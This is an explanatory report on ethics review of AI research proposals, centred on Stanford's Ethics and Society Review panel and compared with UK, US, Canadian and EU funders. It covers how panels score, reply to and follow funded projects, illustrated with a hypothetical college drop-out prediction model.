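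Stanford thought that adding one or two reviewers to an existing merit panel might take the NSF less time than setting up a separate process, and it did not propose that the NSF copy Stanford's own scheme. But reviewers would then weigh harm along with everything else in a single round, as they do at UKRI, and applicants would lose the back-and-forth that the ESR considers a form of coaching. UIDP was concerned that the new steps could make it harder for some institutions to write competitive proposals, and could change the direction of research that raises difficult ethical questions.

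### Other American grants

Few other American agencies have set rules for the AI that their grants pay for. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 funding notices for terms such as "machine learning" and then read the matches. Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence had published the notices between 2009 and 2024. Bateyko and Levy found 407 funding opportunities that paid for AI or encouraged applicants to use it, but only nine grant programmes with review criteria or conditions specifically about AI.

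The real number of grants involving AI is probably higher, because a notice that mentioned only "facial recognition" or "predictive analytics" would not have matched the search. The count also leaves out general rules that also cover AI projects, such as the Common Rule. But those rules would not have helped in the case that opens the paper. The US housing department gave public housing officials money for purchases such as security cameras. Some then used facial recognition to track tenants and video of lease violations to justify evictions. When members of Congress demanded action, the department replied that the officials had broken no rules.

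The department banned automated surveillance in later grants, but it could do little about the earlier ones because agencies can rarely add conditions once funding has begun. If applicants had been required to describe how someone might misuse the cameras, the department might have thought of the ban a year sooner.

The White House has put little pressure on agencies to ask for ethics statements. The Biden administration required agencies to manage the risks of their own AI systems but exempted grants, and the Trump administration's replacement policy does not cover grants either. Bateyko and Levy found one exception. In January 2025, the National Institute of Justice, which was funding evaluations of AI in criminal justice, required applicants to identify the risks that the AI in their studies posed to safety and rights.

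### Canada

Researchers who apply to Canada's federal funders need ethics approval before the funder releases the money, but not when they submit a proposal. *Ethics and integrity*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists this as the main difference from Horizon Europe, where applicants complete a table of ethics issues at the start.

A British team working on drop-out can spend its first months training the model while the committee considers the messages to students, because work that needs approval doesn't hold up the rest. If a Canadian funder held back the whole grant, the team could not hire anyone until the committee had finished. It would also have to describe the trial with students before it knew how well the model worked. This would not fit well with the advice to review AI studies in stages, unless the committee approved the first stage alone and the funder accepted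 this.

### Scoring ethics or making it a condition

The main difference between these systems is whether ethics competes with scientific merit or comes after it.

| Funder or body | What the applicant provides | Who reads it | What a poor answer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, explainable AI call | An answer on ethics, wider effects and data | Up to eight reviewers from other applicant teams | Lower the application's place in the ranking |
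| ESRC, social science data call | The same answer and a data management plan | At least two members of an expert panel | Lead to rejection or a conditional grant |
| UK Statistics Authority | Ratings on 22 items, with reasons | The data ethics team, and sometimes the advisory committee | Delay the project until the researchers reduce the risks or get independent advice |
| NSF, as of November 2024 | A statement of broader impacts, mainly benefits | Merit reviewers | Weaken the case for funding |
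| Canadian federal funders | Ethics approval, after selection | The body that grants approval | Hold up the money |
| Horizon Europe | An ethics self-assessment | Separate ethics experts, after the scientific ranking | Add requirements to the grant or, rarely, prevent it |

When reviewers score ethics together with merit, every applicant has a reason to take ethics seriously, including the many who will not win. But good science can make up for a poor ethics answer, and the team may have no chance to improve it. If the funder instead sets ethics conditions after selecting a project, good science can't make up for failing them, and the team can usually meet them by changing the plan. However, the funder has already chosen the project by then and may be reluctant to lose it.

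British funders use both methods, since a project that scores well still needs its university's approval for any work that requires it. In Britain, the drop-out team should ask a critical colleague to read the ethics answer before the deadline, because the reviewers may never ask follow-up questions. In Canada, it should contact its ethics committee while the funder is still deciding, so that the money is not delayed until the committee's next meeting.

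## Reviewing a statement: how a panel reads, scores and replies

Stanford's ESR panel, like Horizon Europe's ethics experts, reviews proposals after the funder has selected them on merit. The panel sends questions to the researchers and waits for their answers, which reviewers in some British calls cannot do. Bernstein and colleagues describe the first year of these exchanges in enough detail to follow a proposal from start to finish.

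Suppose the drop-out team applies to HAI, Stanford's AI institute, for a seed grant, a small sum for trying out a new idea. The team attaches the sample statement, in which it promised separate error rates and a restricted licence. HAI judges the science to be good and passes the proposal to the ESR.

### Two readers and a private score

To accommodate the ESR, HAI tells it in advance roughly how many proposals to expect and of what kind, so that it can put together a suitable panel, and leaves time in the schedule for the review. HAI also lets the ESR contact applicants before they officially hear whether they have won funding. An email from the panel is usually good news, because HAI forwards only the proposals it would like to fund.

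The ESR gives each proposal to at least two panellists. One comes from the proposal's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and the other brings a different perspective. In the first year the panellists came from nine departments, including history, philosophy, sociology and computer science. For the drop-out project, the pair might be a computer scientist who builds education software and a sociologist. The computer scientist would know whether the model could work with less data, and the sociologist might ask how colleges treat students marked by a computer as likely to fail.

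Both panellists read the whole proposal as well as the statement. They score how much the project's effects on society worry them, from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"), and write comments in answer to three questions:

1. What are the ethical challenges and the possible harms to society?
2. Have the researchers identified principles or strategies for reducing them?
3. Have they built those principles or strategies into the research design?

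The panel scores the project, and the last two questions cover how the researchers have responded to its risks. A careful statement about a dangerous project can still get a 5, and a thin statement about a harmless project may get a 1 with some critical comments.

In the drop-out case, the computer scientist might give a 2 and the sociologist a 4. Both would probably agree with the team that colleges could use the model to turn away poor applicants. Both would also find a principle in the statement, which is to test such models on the groups most likely to lose out. The design question would be harder, because the licence is the team's only protection against that use.

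Researchers never see the score. The chairs, a few senior members who run the process, use it to decide which proposals the panel should discuss and which teams must reply. Any panel that copies this system has to decide how to combine two scores. A proposal scored 1 and 5 has the same average as one scored 3 and 3, but it needs discussion far more, because one panellist has either noticed something the other missed or misunderstood the project.

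To help panellists apply similar standards, the ESR shows them past proposals with the panel's replies, and the chairs hold video calls open to all panellists. Based on the pilot, Bernstein and colleagues expect different panellists to be about equally worried by the same proposal. They are less sure that panellists would name the same kinds of risk, and recommend a study to find out. Until that study is done, applicants cannot know how much of a reply depends on who read their proposal.

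### From the meeting to the recommendation

The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. The panellists who read each proposal describe it and explain their reaction, and the others make suggestions. Early on, members disagreed about how aggressively to point out problems and when to recommend rejection. At least one member was interested in vetoing several projects.

They also discussed whether a flawed method is an ethical problem. In sociology it can be, because a wrong conclusion may mislead policymakers and damage trust in the field. The drop-out project shows why method and ethics are hard to separate. If the team tested its model on the same students used to train it, the error rates would look lower than they really are, and advisers would trust the model too much. An ethics panel could reasonably raise this, because the mistake would harm students. It could leave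 the choice between two equally safe algorithms to the merit reviewers.

By the end of the meeting, the chairs and panellists have decided which proposals to recommend straight away and which teams must answer questions first. Panellists then have a short time to edit their comments.

Every team receives both panellists' written comments, without their names. Teams whose proposals raised little concern also learn that the ESR will recommend their project, and they can ask for a conversation. The other teams have to respond, and from then on they deal with a chair. This protects working relationships between panellists and applicants, who are colleagues at the same university. But an applicant could sometimes guess who had written a comment, because Stanford University's ESR web page named the seven faculty panellists for 2021–22 and their departments.

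The chair passes the team's answer to the panellists who read the proposal, collects their views and replies on behalf of the ESR. If the panel and the team are getting closer to agreement, they continue by email. If not, they can meet. The feedback takes one to two weeks. Researchers attach their answers to the original statement as addenda, so that any new commitment is recorded with the risk it addresses. The ESR then sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision.

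### The first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams to respond, but only ten of the seed-grant teams (29%). Three of those ten went through more than one iteration. The ESR eventually supported every project. It did not consider any of them free of risk, but it judged each team's plan for dealing with the risks appropriate.

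Large projects may give a panel more to ask about. The project that Bernstein and colleagues describe involved six faculty members and planned trials online and in schools, whereas a seed grant may pay for a single experiment.

The totals are weak evidence of how demanding the panel was, because no project failed. The three exchanges that Bernstein and colleagues published are better evidence, although they chose the cases themselves and withheld some details to protect the researchers.

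### The AI tutors

Researchers in computer science, education and psychology applied for the large grant to develop a new generation of AI tutoring systems. They wrote in their statement that the tools would help teachers have more impact, and would teach without a human only where no human was available. The panel raised three issues. The table lists them with the team's answers and a judgement of how well each answer addressed the concern.

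| What the panel asked | What the team answered | Did it meet the concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Could schools use the research to justify cutting teachers' jobs? What makes the system more useful with a teacher than in place of one? | It cited research that ranks teaching among the jobs AI is least likely to displace, and promised to design for a teacher who is in the room | Mostly. Anyone can check the design, but a school could still run the software without a teacher |
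| Will the data come from students of different backgrounds, and how will the team recruit them? | A member who specialises in inclusive education for marginalised communities will lead this work, and the team will test the system with diverse groups | Partly. Someone is responsible for it, but the published commitment has no target for any group |
| How will the team stop the system from concentrating on the students who are easiest to keep? | It described this as one of the questions the research was meant to answer, and promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout | Only a little. The team had no solution yet, and talking to experts does not guarantee one |

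The last concern is that such a system may give less attention to students from poorer families, even if nobody intends it. The system tries different ways of teaching and repeats those that earn a reward, in this case for keeping students engaged over a long period. Students from poorer families drop out more often, so the system may learn that effort spent on them rarely earns the reward.

The panellists passed the proposal because they decided the team had answered their questions with specific measures. This was a fair judgement of the measures for teachers but a lenient one of those for the students most likely to drop out. The panel could have asked the team to compare, after the first trial, how much help the system gave richer and poorer students, and to change the reward if poorer students were getting less.

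The promise about teachers also seems to conflict with the original statement. A system designed for a teacher in the room is not obviously suitable for places without one, which the team had mentioned as an exception. Bernstein and colleagues do not explain how the team resolved this.

### The satellite models and the stress sensor

Two of the seed grants raised a similar concern, that a government could use the results to monitor people, but the panel required only one team to respond.

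The team behind the satellite models came from earth science and computer science. The panellists doubted the team's argument that authoritarian states could already collect the data they needed, and suggested that the researchers find out how people in each region are surveyed now and what the new models might change. This was a good suggestion because it would have tested the team's assumption. The models might add little where the state already watches people closely, but a lot elsewhere.

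The panellists also approved of a "paired forensic model", which Bernstein and colleagues do not describe. It was presumably a second model to help detect misuse of the first. The panellists did not ask for a reply, so the team never had to commit to the regional study, and the concern about surveillance remained.

The stress sensor team came from medicine and electrical engineering, and its statement offered neither a principle nor a design. This omission probably explains why the team had to respond and the satellite team did not, though the ESR has not published the scores for either project. One panellist also pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants information about their own stress levels at the end of a study and, where appropriate, during it. Because that idea concerns the people in the study, it is closer to the institutional ethics board's work than to the panel's.

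A chair met the researchers to discuss the comments, but the researchers' written answer still covered only the study's own data. They later promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in all their papers.

The promise only partly met the concern, because it depends on other developers reading the papers and being persuaded. It would be much stronger if combined with a technical measure from Stanford University's guide for applicants, keeping all data on the user's own device. An employer who bought such a sensor would have no readings to collect, provided that the manufacturer had kept that part of the design.

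### What researchers noticed and what panellists added

The ESR's staff also studied the 35 seed-grant statements and the panel's replies. One author read them all and sorted the risks into 14 themes, and another independently coded a subset. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.96 between the two, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the eight most common themes.

| Theme | Raised in researchers' statements | Raised by panellists |
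|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the institutional ethics board | 14 | 6 |
| Diverse design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to subgroups | 7 | 11 |
| Tool or user error | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |

Researchers most often raised representativeness, which is usually a question about data, while panellists most often raised harms to subgroups. Identifying those harms requires some idea of how a technology affects people after it succeeds. An engineer who has spent years cleaning datasets will readily notice a missing group, but may never have studied how a new tool affects people's jobs.

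The two columns measure slightly different things, however. The staff assigned a panellist's comment to a theme when it raised an issue missing from the statement. Panellists had less reason to mention representativeness, because about half the teams had already mentioned it.

The staff also counted only what teams had written. If a team wrote that its facial recognition system might make mistakes and that users could report them, the staff counted this as a tool error. They counted it as a harm to subgroups only if the team also mentioned that the system might misidentify some groups more often than others.

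Some of the rarest themes are important for AI. No team raised the problem of using public data, such as social media posts, without the knowledge of the people who wrote them, and panellists raised it on two projects. The secrecy of the Zurich experiment angered Reddit's users more than any flaw in its data did, so the low count probably reflects habits in the field more than a lack of risk.

Panellists raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects, which is the best evidence that outside readers notice what researchers miss. But 18 of those 26 were among the 25 projects that did not have to respond, so their teams learned of a risk they had overlooked and received funding without having to address it. Some of those risks were surely small. A panel could still require each team to write one sentence on what it had decided about the new issue, which would take a few minutes and leave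 a record.

At the other extreme, one panellist thought a statement was thorough enough to be a model for future applicants. There were only four projects on which panellists kept entirely to what the statement had covered.

The 14 statements about matters for the institutional ethics board show how easily applicants confuse the two reviews. In a one-page statement, each line about consent forms or data storage leaves less room for harms that no other body will examine. Panellists encouraged the mistake by often asking for more about consent or participants' privacy, even when a team had rightly left them out. In the drop-out project, a panellist might ask where the team keeps the key that links codes to names. The chair could remove that question before the comments go out, or refer the team to its board in one line.

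### Why the 2024 figures do not show a trend

The figures Stanford HAI gave the NSF in November 2024, from more than 160 proposals, look much higher than those from the first year. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of HAI's projects. In the first-year coding, dual use came up in at most 18 of the 35 projects (51%), assuming researchers and panellists never raised it on the same project. Privacy rose from at most 14% to 45%.

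The two sets of figures differ in too many ways to show a trend, so they can't be used to conclude that AI research became more dangerous or that researchers became more alert. Some of the change may be real, because generative AI spread quickly in those years and is easy to misuse.

The categories changed after the first year. "Tool or user error" was a single theme that year but later became two, with faulty tools at 34% and users' mistakes at 23%. "Bias" in the later figures includes both data and algorithms, so it is broader than representativeness. It also overlaps with inequality. Stanford HAI says biased datasets can cause inequality, so one flawed dataset could count under both headings.

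The instructions changed too. Applicants received the list of common risks only after the first year, and the newer template adds its own prompts. People are more likely to mention a risk they have just read about, as the toxicity-prediction team did.

Finally, the first-year coding covers only seed grants, while the 2024 percentages cover HAI's research projects in general and draw on the ESR's whole history. The 2024 percentages probably include many of the first-year projects, so a comparison would count those projects on both sides.

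In at least 37% of first-year projects, panellists raised the need to involve the people affected, but in the later coding they raised those people's exclusion in only 26% of projects. Perhaps teams got better at including them and panellists had less to complain about, but it is just as possible that the staff defined the category more narrowly. To find out, somebody would have to recode a sample of old and new proposals using the same list of themes.

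### Replying to a principle with no design

Stanford HAI sorts the panel's feedback into three kinds. Panellists comment on whether the proposed mitigations are appropriate, ask for details needed to weigh the risks and benefits, and point out additional risks. All three appear in its invented case of the decision tool for doctors. The team in that case offers the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" doctors' judgement.

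A panellist might reply that the principle is not enough to keep doctors from relying on the tool uncritically, and ask how the researchers will apply it in the tool's design and use. The panellist might also raise a risk the researchers had missed, that overreliance on the tool could most hurt patients with complex medical problems, because they need more of a doctor's attention.

In an actual review, the reply could be as short as this:

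> Doctors may accept the tool's suggestions without thinking, and your principle does not yet explain what would prevent this. Which feature of the software will make doctors use their own judgement, and how will you test whether it works? Please also tell us what the tool will do for patients with several illnesses, who may suffer most. This is our main concern, and we need an answer before we recommend the project.

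The panel's reply describes the harm, what the statement is missing, and what a good answer would contain. The panel leaves the solution to the researchers, who know the software. They might make commitments that a later reader could check. For example, they might decide that the tool will show no suggestion for patients with more than two serious conditions, and promise to plant wrong suggestions in a test with invented patients and count how often doctors follow them.

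A panellist who wrote only "please elaborate on automation bias" would probably get a paragraph defining automation bias. Similarly, the panel reviewing the stress sensor asked for design features and received an account of data protection. A question that mentioned the employer, such as "What will stop a company that buys this sensor from reading its staff's stress levels?", would have been harder to misread.

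If no mitigation is good enough for the risk, or the ones that would work are not feasible, the ESR explains to the team why it believes the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and tells the funder.

### Coaching and refereeing

In its guide, the ESR describes its role as that of "a coach, not a reviewer". A journal or grant referee judges the document as it stands and counts every fault against the author, whereas a coach points out problems so that the author can fix them in the next version without being marked down.

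Margaret Levi, one of the ESR's founders, calls it more of a "collaborative than a compliance model" in a Stanford University interview. Academics find this hard to put into practice because they spend much of their careers refereeing. Bernstein and colleagues admit that panellists tend to act as reviewers and that the problem remains unsolved.

Their own figures support this. Panellists raised new risks on 26 projects and pushed researchers to think further on 22, but they suggested a specific mitigation on only six. They pointed to relevant earlier work on four projects and suggested a collaborator on two. On nine projects, one of the two panellists had nothing to add. The typical reply therefore raised more problems for researchers but gave them little help in solving them.

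Several of the 16 researchers interviewed complained about this. One engineer had received a series of questions beginning "have you thought of", and the team had already thought of most of the points. Another said the panellists had picked at details in the statement, as in a paper review, when the team had hoped for perspectives it had never considered. Both would probably have preferred the panellists to spend more of their time on the project and less on the statement.

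Researchers also wanted to know how serious each problem was. A medical researcher said the hard part is deciding how important a particular concern is, and that the ESR had not helped with this. Panellists had already scored every project for concern, but the ESR does not share the scores. One reason to withhold them is that applicants who saw a 4 might argue about the number. A panel can avoid such arguments and still show which concerns matter most by marking each comment as essential or optional, or by putting the most important one first.

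After several rounds, another engineer felt that the last was "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the research design. To this engineer, the process seemed much like applying to the institutional ethics board. Another researcher received comments on data collection after the team had already collected the data. Panellists can avoid both problems by checking the proposal's timetable and asking only about decisions that are still open.

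An earth scientist who studies sea levels gave the most positive account. The panel had asked how the team would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The scientist explained that this was not the practice in the field, because living near an ice sheet does not expose a community to greater sea-level effects. The panel accepted this and dropped the question. The scientist said it had been like dealing with real people, and that it would have felt like serving a bureaucracy if the panel had insisted on an answer for its form.

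Outsiders to a field sometimes ask questions based on a mistake. This does little damage when the researchers can explain and the panel can drop the point. But in UKRI's recent AI call, such a misunderstanding would have counted against the applicant.

For the drop-out project, a refereeing panellist might write this:

> The applicants have not adequately considered misuse by third parties.

A coaching panellist could make the same point in a way that the team can use:

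> A company could copy your method from the paper and use it to score college applicants, and your licence would not bind it. Could the model work with only information that colleges collect after students enrol? If not, what else would prevent that use? We need an answer to this, but our other comments are suggestions that you can ignore if they do not fit.

The longer comment takes perhaps ten more minutes to write. The reviewer also has to check whether the suggestion is sensible, so the ESR needs one panellist from the field. Here the team would probably agree to leave out the application files.

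Bernstein and colleagues suggest replacing written answers with a short meeting between the ESR and each team that does not pass at once. A meeting might feel less hostile and would look less like an application to an ethics board. But it would take more of the panel's time, and it would have to end with a written commitment so that someone could later check what the team had agreed to do.

Coaching has limits because applicants know that the panel can delay their grant, so even a friendly question puts some pressure on them. The ESR can reduce this pressure by making clear which questions need answers, but cannot remove it.

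Four of the researchers interviewed said the panel's feedback was the most helpful part of the process. Three others, all from teams that had to respond, said the most helpful part was the chance to revise their statement.

### The scheme in 2026

The ESR still reviews proposals. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, with applications due by 18 August and awards due in November. Applicants had to include a one-page ethics statement, as they did under the *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*. The panel could ask for more detail.

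HAI may have changed how it uses the panel's recommendations. In the first year, it finished its merit review before the panel's review began. The 2026 call lists the ESR's recommendations among its selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. This may only be a different description of the same process. But if HAI now weighs the panel's view when choosing between proposals, a team could lose a grant because its frank statement drew many comments, and applicants would have a new reason to play down their risks.

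The call also requires less at the end of a project than at the start. Teams must file a final report within thirty days on their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the list leaves out the promises in their ethics statements. Bernstein and colleagues had planned for the ESR to review each project again through its annual grant report. If the drop-out team had promised to publish error rates, HAI could find them through the list of publications. A promise to consult students would be harder to check, because the consultation might not appear in any paper.

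The panel has also worked outside HAI's competitions. The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, reports that the panel has received requests to review individual projects and that its staff had begun expanding the scheme to other areas of engineering and technology. One staff member, Quinn Waeiss, has run mock reviews in a Stanford course on designing AI, so some students will have practised reviewing before writing their own proposals.

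It is less clear whether HAI's biggest grants go through the ESR. Under Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, each winning team can receive up to $500,000 in its first year and up to $2 million more over the next two. The call covers the short letter that teams send first, in which they describe the project's "risks and payoffs", and it does not mention the ESR. Full proposals have separate requirements, which may include an ethics statement. This matters because, in the panel's first year, it had questions for every large project but for fewer than a third of the small ones.

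## Setting up a panel and deciding its powers

The ESR can make researchers answer its questions only because HAI agreed to hold back grant money until the panel has finished. Bernstein and colleagues consider this partnership with the funder the scheme's most critical institutional feature. A university that wants its own panel should therefore find a willing funder before it recruits panel members. The funder has to allow extra time and let outsiders influence its grants, and some programmes will refuse.

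### Choosing a funder

An internal grant programme is the easiest partner because the university already controls the money, but it covers only the projects it funds. A Stanford team funded by a programme that has not joined the ESR does not go through the panel, however risky its project.

A new panel could start with the largest grants, because a higher proportion of those projects need to discuss their plans with it. In the ESR's first year, one large project had to respond for every two readings the panel did, compared with one small project for every seven.

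Companies don't usually award grants to their own staff, but they do decide which teams get more people. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could ask for an ethics review when a team requests an intern or a permanent post.

The panel also needs its own money, preferably from several sources, because a panel paid only by the funder whose projects it reviews would have a reason not to annoy that funder. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the ESR's support came from the university's ethics and technology hub, the NSF, a network of universities that promotes public interest technology, and HAI itself.

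### Panellists and their workload

Fifteen panellists served in the ESR's first year. Each of the 35 seed-grant proposals needed two readers, which made 70 readings, or about five per panellist. David Magnus, one of the founders, said in a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences *Q&A* that the biggest challenge is scale, because reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 35 or 40. The table estimates the workload at those sizes from the first year's figures, assuming the same share of teams had to respond.

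| Proposals | Faculty readings | Panellists, at five readings each | Teams that must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70 | 14 | 10 |
| 400 | 800 | 160 | 114 |
| 400, after staff triage | 400 | 80 | 114 |
| 4,000, after staff triage | 4,000 | 800 | 1,143 |

Under a triage system, staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students would read every proposal first and pass only the riskier ones to professors. Bernstein and colleagues thought this could halve the faculty's work, because many grants carry no substantial risk to society. Teams whose proposals were not passed on would still get written comments from the staff and could ask to talk to a professor.

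When staff triage proposals, panellists can't raise issues on the ones filtered out. In the first year, panellists raised new issues on most of the seed projects that passed without having to respond, and staff would filter out many projects of that kind. Staff might have noticed the same issues, but nobody has tested this. A panel could check by sending professors a random tenth of the proposals that staff had marked as low-risk.

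Triage also does not reduce the work of the chairs, who handle all the exchanges with teams that have to respond. The ESR has four faculty co-chairs, so with 114 teams each would manage nearly 30 conversations. A panel that wanted to answer within two weeks would need either more chairs or grant deadlines spread over the year.

Finding enough reviewers is a bigger obstacle than covering the hours. If one reading takes two hours, including the comments, 800 readings take 1,600 hours, about one person's working year. A university could afford that salary, but one full-time reader could not replace an engineer, a sociologist and a doctor, whose different views are the reason for having a panel. Stanford has not had to solve this problem yet because the ESR's annual load has hardly grown. It reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and, by Stanford HAI's count, just over 160 in about five years.

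In the United States, it is hard to give this work to institutional ethics boards because, under the Common Rule, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying research findings. Many academic boards also lack resources and struggle to keep up with the research they have to review, as Comeau, Silverman and colleagues (2024) report in *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*, a paper about portable brain scanners. Aucouturier and Grinbaum warn that extra duties without extra resources could make all of a committee's reviews worse.

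The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) found that ethics committee members are often unpaid volunteers who may lack the time to review an application in full. The British study drew on workshops with 42 people from AI and data science research institutions. The institute wants funders to pay for members' time and for outside experts.

It also recommends that committees include people the research will affect. The ESR's panel has had none, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. For the drop-out project, a useful panellist might be someone who left college in the first year, or an adviser who has tried to persuade students to stay. They would need to be paid because, unlike professors, they don't have a salary that covers committee work.

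A panel should not let a dean review proposals from researchers they have authority over, because few researchers would feel free to reject a suggestion from their own dean. One of the ESR's founders was a dean with authority over some of the applicants and panellists, so Bernstein and colleagues kept that founder away from the data when they evaluated the scheme.

### A condition or an offer

A voluntary panel avoids most of the arguments about power, but the ESR's survey suggests that some researchers would not use it. Among those whose projects had passed without a further response, 37% said they would submit to the ESR again only if they had to. The rest of that group, and everyone who had been through an iteration, would do so voluntarily. The true share of reluctant researchers may be higher, because researchers on a third of the projects did not answer the survey and a few interviewees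 had applied for the grant partly because of the ethics review.

A funder can also require a statement but ask for very little in it. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* requires one to three paragraphs on the ethical challenges of the work and its possible implications, which takes an applicant perhaps an hour. It does not require the team to say what they will do about those implications. The ESR's early applicants used the same freedom to argue that their risks were unlikely. A funder that wants a short statement would do better to ask for one risk and one commitment.

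### The power to refuse

At Stanford, the panel advises the funder, which makes the decision. If the researchers and the panel cannot agree, HAI's executive leadership settles the case, according to Stanford University's guide for applicants. Bernstein and colleagues regard a recommendation against funding as a last resort, for when long discussion has failed to produce a workable plan. The panel made no such recommendation in its first year. Stanford HAI's 2024 evidence to the NSF describes how the panel would make one but gives no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has made any since.

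Researchers mostly agreed in a survey that the ESR should have the power to reject "an especially ethically problematic proposal", and none disagreed more than mildly. The wording made agreement easy, since hardly anyone would defend such a proposal. Everyone who answered had also just had a project approved.

Researchers expressed more doubt in the interviews, which were longer. Eleven of the 16 agreed, to varying degrees, that the panel should be able to reject such a proposal. Five of the eleven strongly preferred discussion. They wanted every team to have the chance to revise its statement, and the panel to reject a proposal only after a documented point, if the team still would not engage. Four interviewees expected the panel to weigh harm against benefit, as institutional boards do. An earth scientist who favoured the power to reject said investigators often aren't qualified to make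 that judgement about their own work.

Most of the doubters were engineers. One feared that funding decisions would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. That worry is more realistic now, because Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 calls list the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

Another engineer argued that troubling research will happen anyway, so it is more important to investigate it than to prevent it. This argument supports studying a risk much better than it supports creating one. Measuring how easily employers could misuse a stress sensor gives other people information they need, but releasing a toxicity-prediction tool without safeguards adds to the danger, even if a rival would have released one a year later.

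A third engineer thought a panel should stop research only if it is demonstrably hurting people, and that if the concern is only about what the research could become, the panel should trust that the questions researchers ask will lead to good results. Speculation can go too far, because almost any method has some imaginable misuse. But a panel that had to wait for evidence of harm could never stop the toxicity tool, because nobody has been poisoned when a team is still writing its proposal. A fairer rule would make the panel write down who could get hurt and how, what mitigation it asked for, and why the team's answer is not enough. Under that rule, the drop-out project could go ahead once the team had agreed to leave out application files.

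A medical researcher made the best case against a veto, arguing that an institutional review board is in real trouble if it approves too many experiments that turn out to be harmful. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) faces nothing similar, and the researcher doubted how much authority it should have if it isn't "taking arrows" when a project goes wrong. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that after missing a risk, the panel might publish a short statement acknowledging it and reflect on how to do better, which is a mild penalty.

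However, a body that is blamed for harmful projects but never for blocking good ones will tend to reject too many. So it is sensible to give the final decision to the funder, which has an interest in good research and has to answer for bad projects. The weakness is that HAI's leadership has already chosen the project on merit by the time a dispute arrives. Publishing the number of disputes each year, with the reasons but without names, would show whether the leadership ever sides with the panel.

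A funder can also avoid an all-or-nothing decision by paying in stages. Teams with Stanford HAI's largest grants compete for more money after the first year through a progress report, a public presentation and a private interview. The 2026 call does not mention ethics at that stage, but the interviewers could easily ask whether the team had kept its ethics commitments.

### Objections to the panel itself

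Even a panel that only advises can delay a grant, and some researchers will see that as a threat to academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still look for money elsewhere. That is fair for a $75,000 grant at Stanford, but if every major funder adopted a similar panel, refusal could end a project for anyone without private money. The reply also conflicts with the main reason for attaching the panel to funding, which is that nearly every researcher needs a grant. This makes the panel harder to avoid, so it reaches more of the researchers who would rather not take part, but it also leaves them less freedom.

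The founders admit that the question would change if such reviews became widespread. They propose that the panel publish the principles it uses. This would help whether or not other funding exists, because applicants could object when the panel departed from those principles. The founders have not settled how much mitigation is enough, and most disputes would be about this.

The founders want a cross-section of respected professors to judge proposals, so that a frustrated researcher at least knows that the decision came from reputable people. Debra Satz, the philosopher among the founders, adds that ethicists should not pronounce from "on high", and that computer scientists, philosophers and political scientists understand a problem better when they discuss it together. These are good reasons for a professor to accept the panel's view, but they do little for a student who is scored by a model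 and has no colleagues on the panel. Adding members of the public would address this better than adding more disciplines.

Objections about delay and burden have been weaker than the founders expected. Michael Bernstein had prepared for complaints about red tape, but every researcher who answered the survey was willing to submit again. None of those interviewed wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they couldn't have taken part if the process had been much more demanding. This reply to the objections does not depend on other funding, but it requires the process to stay at about one page and two weeks. The people who gave these answers had all won grants, and the unsuccessful applicants had also written a page, which the ESR never read.

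The last objection is that a panel protects the university more than the public. In the survey, 73% of researchers agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, as did everyone who had been through an iteration. They may be right, perhaps because their projects improved, but a panel that improved nothing would protect the university just as well. Bernstein and colleagues warn that too light a touch would turn the process into "ethicswashing". They also recommend panels to companies partly to manage reputational risk and get ahead of regulation, which are the motives that make critics suspicious. The best answer to those critics would be a public record of what teams promised and what they did, which a panel can produce only if it follows projects after they are funded.

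### Following projects after approval

A panel that reads only proposals cannot catch a problem the team has not yet encountered. For example, the drop-out team might start its trial and find that tutoring places are scarce. Advisers might then begin giving them to students with middling risk scores, because those with the highest scores look hopeless. The students most likely to leave would get less help than before.

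The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many harms in AI research become evident only at later stages, and that a single committee will struggle to predict them. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that early review has also become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, who want to get it done and start work. They propose adding a second review that looks back at the research.

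| Method | In the drop-out project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A short update to the panel | After six months, the team marks each promise as kept, changed or dropped | The team has to notice problems and admit them |
| Review at fixed stages | The panel reads the plan again before the first message to students and before publication | Each stage can cause a delay |
| An ethicist embedded in the team | The ethicist attends meetings and hears how advisers are using the scores | It costs part of a salary, and the ethicist may grow too close to the team |
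| Review after the project | Reviewers compare the finished model with the statement | It comes too late for the students in the trial |

Bernstein and colleagues chose the first method, and wanted teams to report any project change that called for another conversation. Teams with long grants can do this in the annual grant report, but HAI's seed grants last only one year, so the first report arrives after the team has spent the money. The HAI-Hoover programme requires a brief report after six months, when a team can still change course.

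Updates add to the panel's work. If a panel approved 35 projects a year and read one update a year from each for three years, it would soon have 105 updates a year on top of its 70 first readings. Staff could handle most of the updates, because checking whether a team has published its error rates does not require academic expertise.

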